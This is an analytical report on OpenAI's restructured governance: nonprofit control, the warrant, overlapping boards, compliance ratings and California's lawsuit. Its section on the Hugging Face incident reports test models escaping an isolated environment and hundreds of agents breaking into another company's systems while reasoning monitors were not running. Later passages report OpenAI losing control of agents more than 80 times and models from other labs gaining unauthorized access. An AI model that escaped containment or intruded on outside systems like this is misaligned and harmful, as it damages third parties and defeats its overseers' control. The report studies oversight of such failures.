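The PBC's other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The authors feared that investors would use this power against directors who cared too much about the mission. They took some comfort from the nonprofit's 26% stake, which they thought would make such a vote harder to win.

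How much harder it is to remove a director depends on which shares count. Suppose each share has one vote and the nonprofit opposes the removal. If the threshold is two-thirds of all shares, the other shareholders, who hold 74%, must cast about 90% of their votes for removal. But Fried and Reiter read Article V of the certificate as requiring two-thirds of the shares that the nonprofit does not hold. On that reading, holders of about 49% of the company could remove a director.

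The difference is large for Microsoft, which holds roughly 27%, while employees and other investors hold 47%. Microsoft would need support from holders of about 84% of the employee and other investor shares under the first reading, but slightly less than half under the second. Fried and Reiter specify which shares are excluded, so the lower threshold is the safer assumption, and the nonprofit's 26% probably offers no protection here.

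Even so, investors could not take over the board by removing directors. The PBC's board had seven members at the closing, so investors could remove only two in a year, and the nonprofit would choose the replacements. Fried and Reiter conclude that the power "appears to have little bite." It might still make individual directors more cautious about angering investors.

### The stake and the warrant

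The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. The warrant pays out only if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit could receive from it.

If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise in the share price would make the company worth $5 trillion and the nonprofit's existing shares worth $1.3 trillion. The warrant would add value only above that point. If the price rose ninefold, the existing shares would be worth $1.17 trillion and the warrant would be worth nothing.

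The authors understood the target as a tenfold rise in the share price within 15 years. They worried that it would lead the nonprofit to favor speed when the public needed caution, and so bias the safety committee's decisions about releasing models. However, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the share price is tested when the warrant expires after 15 years, in 2040. If so, reaching the target in 2030 would earn the nonprofit no more than reaching it in 2040. To meet the target, the price would have to grow by an average of about 17% a year.

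The warrant therefore rewards speed less directly than the authors suggested. It could still encourage risk-taking, because it pays nothing if the price ends just below the target and pays more the further the price rises above it. The ordinary shares also create a conflict, since every 1% rise in the PBC's value adds $1.3 billion to the nonprofit's assets. The people responsible for those assets must also decide when safety requires the PBC to slow down.

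Public information is not enough to judge whether the nonprofit got a fair price for giving up its claim to profits above the caps. The authors said they would be pleased if the 26% stake and the warrant together matched the expected value of what the nonprofit had before, based on the projections OpenAI gave investors, but they thought this unlikely.

### The overlapping boards

At the closing, the nonprofit had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance" and help the mission and commercial success advance together. The authors saw it as the main reason to doubt that the nonprofit's control would mean much.

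Seven of the eight people with the power to replace the PBC's board would be deciding whether to replace themselves. The authors wrote that if these directors were loyal mainly to the PBC, the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" for protecting the mission and would instead protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. They cited a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special powers to fend off a takeover by Musk.

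The mission-only rule reduces the conflict for directors who sit on both boards, because they then have the same duty on each when making safety and security decisions. The conflict remains in other decisions, and in deciding what counts as a safety issue. These directors may also find it hard to reject a product at the nonprofit after supporting it at the PBC. Three of the safety committee's four members sat on both boards.

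The agreements do little about this. If the nonprofit's board stayed at eight members, moving a second director off the PBC's board would still leave six of them on both. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but the PBC's own chief compliance officer provides it with outside lawyers.

### Harsher verdicts

Other critics gave the new structure less credit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try in November 2023, when it fired Altman, but the attempt's failure supports Weissman's argument more than it weakens it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also cites the nearly identical boards and the directors' tendency to defer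 to Altman as reasons for doubt.

Before the deal, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had urged the attorneys general to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. It argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023. The "Not For Private Gain" authors gave more weight to what a determined board or attorney general could do with the new legal powers.

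The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz focused on the money, estimating in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that hundreds of billions of dollars in value were being taken from the nonprofit. The authors also expected a loss for the public but gave no figure.

Aguilar and Bracy argued on behalf of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition in July 2026 that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value, so a court or regulator could still demand more equity for it. That claim is hard to reconcile with Delaware's use of Moelis and with OpenAI's statement that independent financial advisers had advised the nonprofit's board. But Jennings's announcement gave no valuation, and the California agreement lists the deal's fairness among the things Bonta relied on without explaining how anyone measured it.

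### The five indicators

The authors thought that how OpenAI used the new structure could matter more than its legal terms. They named five things to watch over the following year:

1. Directors on both boards take their dual loyalties seriously, and OpenAI reports publicly on how they manage them.
2. The nonprofit appoints a new, independent director with expertise relevant to overseeing safety and security.
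3. The nonprofit appoints a qualified chief executive who is independent of the PBC, which would exclude Altman.
4. The Safety and Security Committee gets substantial resources, including full-time staff and outside experts.
5. OpenAI becomes more transparent. The authors wanted it to disclose the warrant's terms, the September 2024 document on the committee's powers, and how it would carry out the stop-and-assist commitment.

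They also wanted the attorneys general to check OpenAI's compliance themselves and to require the committee to record its reasons for important safety decisions as it made them.

OpenAI could miss almost all of these indicators without breaching the agreements. For instance, it has to publish an annual report but does not have to include any of the documents the authors requested. It also does not have to recruit a safety expert to the nonprofit's board, because the California agreement requires only that a current director serve exclusively on that board.

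## The first year under the agreements

By September 2026 the authors could check the restructuring agreements against nearly a year of OpenAI's conduct. Whitmer, Dong and Calvin wrote the new assessment with Ben Rashkovich, of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Brian McGrail, of Encode. Hedley did not sign it. Not For Private Gain (2026) rated 20 commitments on the public evidence:

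| Rating | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; the nonprofit's Class N stock; an unchanged mission; publication of the Charter; the safety committee's power to require safety measures |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Nonprofit directors' duties; charitable assets in California; nonprofit approval of major changes; the safety committee's status and approval right; its chair's access to PBC meetings; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice; training for directors on both boards |
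| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; resources for the nonprofit; an independent majority on the PBC's board |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict of interest policies and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board; the first annual report |

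"Presumed compliant" means little more than that the authors saw no sign of a breach. The meetings with the attorneys general have this rating, for instance, although nothing about them is public. So does the safety committee's approval right, which the authors had counted among the main gains of the restructuring. OpenAI has not published the contract that creates this right or confirmed that it is in force. Four of the five firm ratings concern things that are easy to check, such as where OpenAI has its headquarters. The 13 favorable ratings out of 20 are therefore weak evidence that the nonprofit oversees the company well.

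### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models. Hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack over a weekend. OpenAI did not realize its models were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

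The authors treat the incident as the most significant test of the agreements so far. Safety and security is the one area where PBC directors must consider only the mission and where the nonprofit can overrule the company. The incident involved a series of safety and security decisions: how to test a model of unknown ability, how closely to supervise it, what to do when agents misbehaved, and how soon to resume.

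Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. On 27 June, its responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required." After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI's monitors for its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident." The authors conclude that the hack was foreseeable and avoidable, and these facts support that conclusion.

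A breach of the mission-only rule is harder to establish. The rule limits what the PBC's directors may consider, but OpenAI has described only decisions made by employees. The authors give no evidence that a director knew of the warnings, or that anyone kept the tests running to protect investors' returns. The staff may simply have misjudged the danger.

The authors also write that they do not know whether the Safety and Security Committee played any part in these events, or whether OpenAI had told it about earlier failures to contain its models. They have shown that the PBC's safety practices failed, but they are inferring, reasonably, that the nonprofit was not watching closely enough. If the committee did not know about the earlier failures, its right to review safety practices was of little use when it was needed, and if it did know, it allowed the testing to continue.

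The authors note that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during testing, but they judge OpenAI's incident "arguably the most serious in scope, sophistication, and impact."

### Delays, pauses and safety policies

The best evidence that the committee does its job comes from Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the case over OpenAI's restructuring. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that OpenAI delay a model, and that its questions before final review had delayed other models as well. OpenAI had not pushed back. Based on this testimony, the authors rated the committee's power to halt releases as "compliant" and called its use encouraging.

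Kolter's testimony shows that the committee has real power to delay releases, but not how demanding it has been. The authors don't know when or why it asked for the delays, so some may predate the restructuring. If the company hasn't pushed back, that could mean that it respects the committee or that the committee has asked for little. The testimony also came two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which happened during testing, before there was any release for the committee to delay.

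OpenAI also slowed down after the incident. In August it announced stricter security for work on Astra, then its forthcoming model, and paused a significant share of Astra's training and evaluation until that work met the new standard. It said the committee would oversee its investigation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had asked the state to strengthen the AI safety law it had once opposed. These steps were costly or at least awkward for a company in a race, but OpenAI took them after the harm had occurred, and the authors found no public account of whether the committee required any of them.

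The authors were more critical of OpenAI's written safety policies. The Preparedness Framework, its main policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025. It requires a review at least once a year, yet the current text does not mention the new corporate structure or the committee's power to halt a release. It also has no safeguards for models at the "critical" level of capability, because OpenAI planned to write them before any model reached that level. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model with critical cyber capabilities. It had not yet updated the framework, so in the authors' view it was improvising the safeguards. They credited OpenAI for promising an update on 18 August, but thought such a policy should come before a serious incident.

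In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. The authors call it a watered-down version of the older policy. It leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capability in certain fields, it mostly covers models released to outsiders, and it says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own published framework.

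The authors doubt OpenAI's commitment to the stricter promises because of the omissions. A more charitable explanation is that any company will promise less in a document the state can enforce, even if it intends to keep its other promises. The Preparedness Framework remained in effect, and OpenAI applied it when it paused work on Astra. But if the state can enforce only the narrower document, the stricter promises depend even more on the nonprofit.

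The enforceable promises are also in dispute. After Astra's release, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### Staff and money for the nonprofit

The second potential breach concerns the staff and resources that the PBC owes the nonprofit. The authors found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The committee consists of part-time directors. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring. The hires whose roles OpenAI announced work on grants and general operations. The nonprofit still had no chief executive.

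This is a serious weakness, but it may not be a breach by the PBC. Under the California agreement, the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what support is reasonable. The PBC broke its promise if the nonprofit asked for staff and the PBC refused. If the nonprofit never asked, its own directors are responsible for the failure, though the authors presumed they would comply with their duties. Neither the contract governing this support nor any request made under it is public.

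At the trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not, and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization." The authors accept that the nonprofit is not supposed to do safety research, but they object that Taylor left out its oversight of the PBC, which they consider its most important function.

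Taylor's answer is weak evidence of how he sees the committee, because the question was about research. Kolter's account of actual delays should count for more. Still, Taylor leads the board that is supposed to check whether the PBC ensures safety. His description is also consistent with the nonprofit's hiring, which had brought in people to give money away but apparently nobody to oversee the company.

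The authors approved of the subjects of the grantmaking, which include life sciences, AI resilience and the economic effects of AI, and of early hires such as Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the work on AI resilience. But they thought the spending was slow. The nonprofit planned to give at least $1 billion over a year, while its stake was worth between $190 billion and $222 billion after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. That is about half a percent of its assets, whereas a private foundation would have to pay out about 5%, or roughly $10 billion. The comparison is a little harsh, since the nonprofit holds most of its wealth in shares of a company that is not yet listed. But Altman had said he expected OpenAI to have AGI internally by the end of the year, which makes a slow start difficult to explain.

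The authors also worried that the nonprofit might pay for things the PBC would otherwise have funded. The nonprofit became a founding partner of RAISE US, a group that helps American workers adapt to AI, whereas Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses. OpenAI had also reportedly proposed that AI companies give the US government a 5% stake, without saying whether its own contribution would come from the nonprofit's shares.

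### Who counts as independent

The third potential breach concerns the PBC's board, which must have a majority of independent directors. When the authors wrote, eight of the nine directors were independent under a narrow definition, since only Altman works for OpenAI. But the authors counted six, including Altman, with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, another large customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards on the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. They lead the banks Nubank and BNY, which also buy from OpenAI.

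If all six ties were disqualifying, only three of the nine directors would be independent. But the agreements let the PBC's board decide which ties matter, and OpenAI has not published the standard the board uses. An attorney general would therefore have to show that the board had misjudged its own members, which is much harder than counting how many directors are employees.

*OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 assessment by other critics, adds a direct link between directors' financial interests and OpenAI's spending. About two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and Brockman personally held shares. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition probably published the report card, since it cites a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its writers' own, and Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate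 execs' ties* that the coalition had asked Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract.

The *Report Card* is harsher than the authors on other points. It accuses OpenAI of dropping "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring, while the authors rated the mission unchanged because they knew of no public change since October 2025.

OpenAI did make one board change that the authors had wanted. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at the company, to the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He does not sit on the PBC's board, so his appointment met the requirement for a second nonprofit-only director, about seven weeks before the deadline. It also settled one of the two ratings the authors had left open.

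The *Report Card* gives OpenAI credit for meeting the minimum "but not the intent," because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still serve on both boards. That is true of the board as a whole, but it gives OpenAI too little credit for the appointment. OpenAI could have complied by taking an existing director off the PBC's board. Instead it appointed a specialist, which also met the authors' November request for a new director with safety expertise, and put him on the committee where that expertise matters most.

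In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over three. He asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results," which is similar to what the authors wanted from the first annual report.

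### The first annual report

Counting from the restructuring, the authors expected the PBC's first annual report on its progress toward the mission around late October 2026. They asked OpenAI to cover eight topics, four of which concern the Safety and Security Committee:

- what counts as a "safety and security" decision, with the relevant wording from the committee's contract;
- when the committee has used its powers, what part it played before the Hugging Face incident, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon;
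- what staff, money and technology the committee receives, in figures that outsiders can compare from year to year;
- how OpenAI told the committee about safety incidents, and what the committee did in response.

The other four are how directors on both boards handle conflicts between their duties, how OpenAI would carry out the stop-and-assist commitment, how the PBC decides which directors are independent, and whether the nonprofit's powers would survive an initial public offering (IPO). The agreements do not require the PBC to discuss any of these. A report mostly about grants and product launches could meet the agreements' requirements, and the authors expected philanthropy to be a prominent part of it.

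The request about the IPO is the most urgent, because OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. The nonprofit's power to appoint and remove directors looks fairly safe, because the PBC cannot weaken the Class N stock on its own. But the nonprofit's board, which overlaps heavily with the PBC's, might agree to give up some of that power. Outsiders cannot tell whether an IPO would end or change the committee's approval right, because that right rests on an unpublished contract.

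OpenAI does not appear to have published the report by early December 2026. If it has not, the PBC is more than a month late by the authors' calculation and has missed one of the few commitments that outsiders can check.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta's office was investigating the Hugging Face incident by early September, and issued subpoenas to OpenAI. On 16 November he sued the nonprofit and the PBC in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up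 profits from the practices he calls risky.

The complaint also states that OpenAI had recently told Bonta's office that it lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. This considerably broadens the authors' question about what the committee knew.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The state says that in answer to its subpoenas it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The authors had presumed that OpenAI was keeping its promise of regular meetings with the attorneys general, and it may have been, since it promised only that its people would be available. But if Bonta's account is accurate, the meetings did not get him the detailed information he wanted about incidents.

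OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that four outside research organizations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If those organizations can publish freely, the public may learn some of what the authors wanted from the annual report.

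The suit does not depend on the restructuring agreements. Its caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies with no connection to a charity, and the complaint's introduction mentions neither the agreements nor the mission-only rule. The suit complicates the authors' May 2025 warning that, short of criminal activity, the attorneys general could not act directly against a PBC board that put profit ahead of purpose. Bonta has now brought a civil case against the PBC without going through the nonprofit.

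The warning was too broad, but much of it stands. To use these laws, Bonta has to prove that OpenAI deceived or endangered people. He could not use them just because directors made a lawful, seemingly harmless decision that put profit over the mission, which was the authors' main concern. He also sued four months after the incident became public, whereas the committee can stop a model before its release. The agreements are still the more direct way to enforce the mission, though no court has tested them yet.

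If the case produces evidence that directors put growth ahead of safety, that evidence would also support a later claim under the mission-only rule. However, any penalty against the nonprofit would come out of charitable assets that Bonta is also responsible for protecting. The People of California are the only plaintiff, so the case does not test Delaware's parallel agreement.
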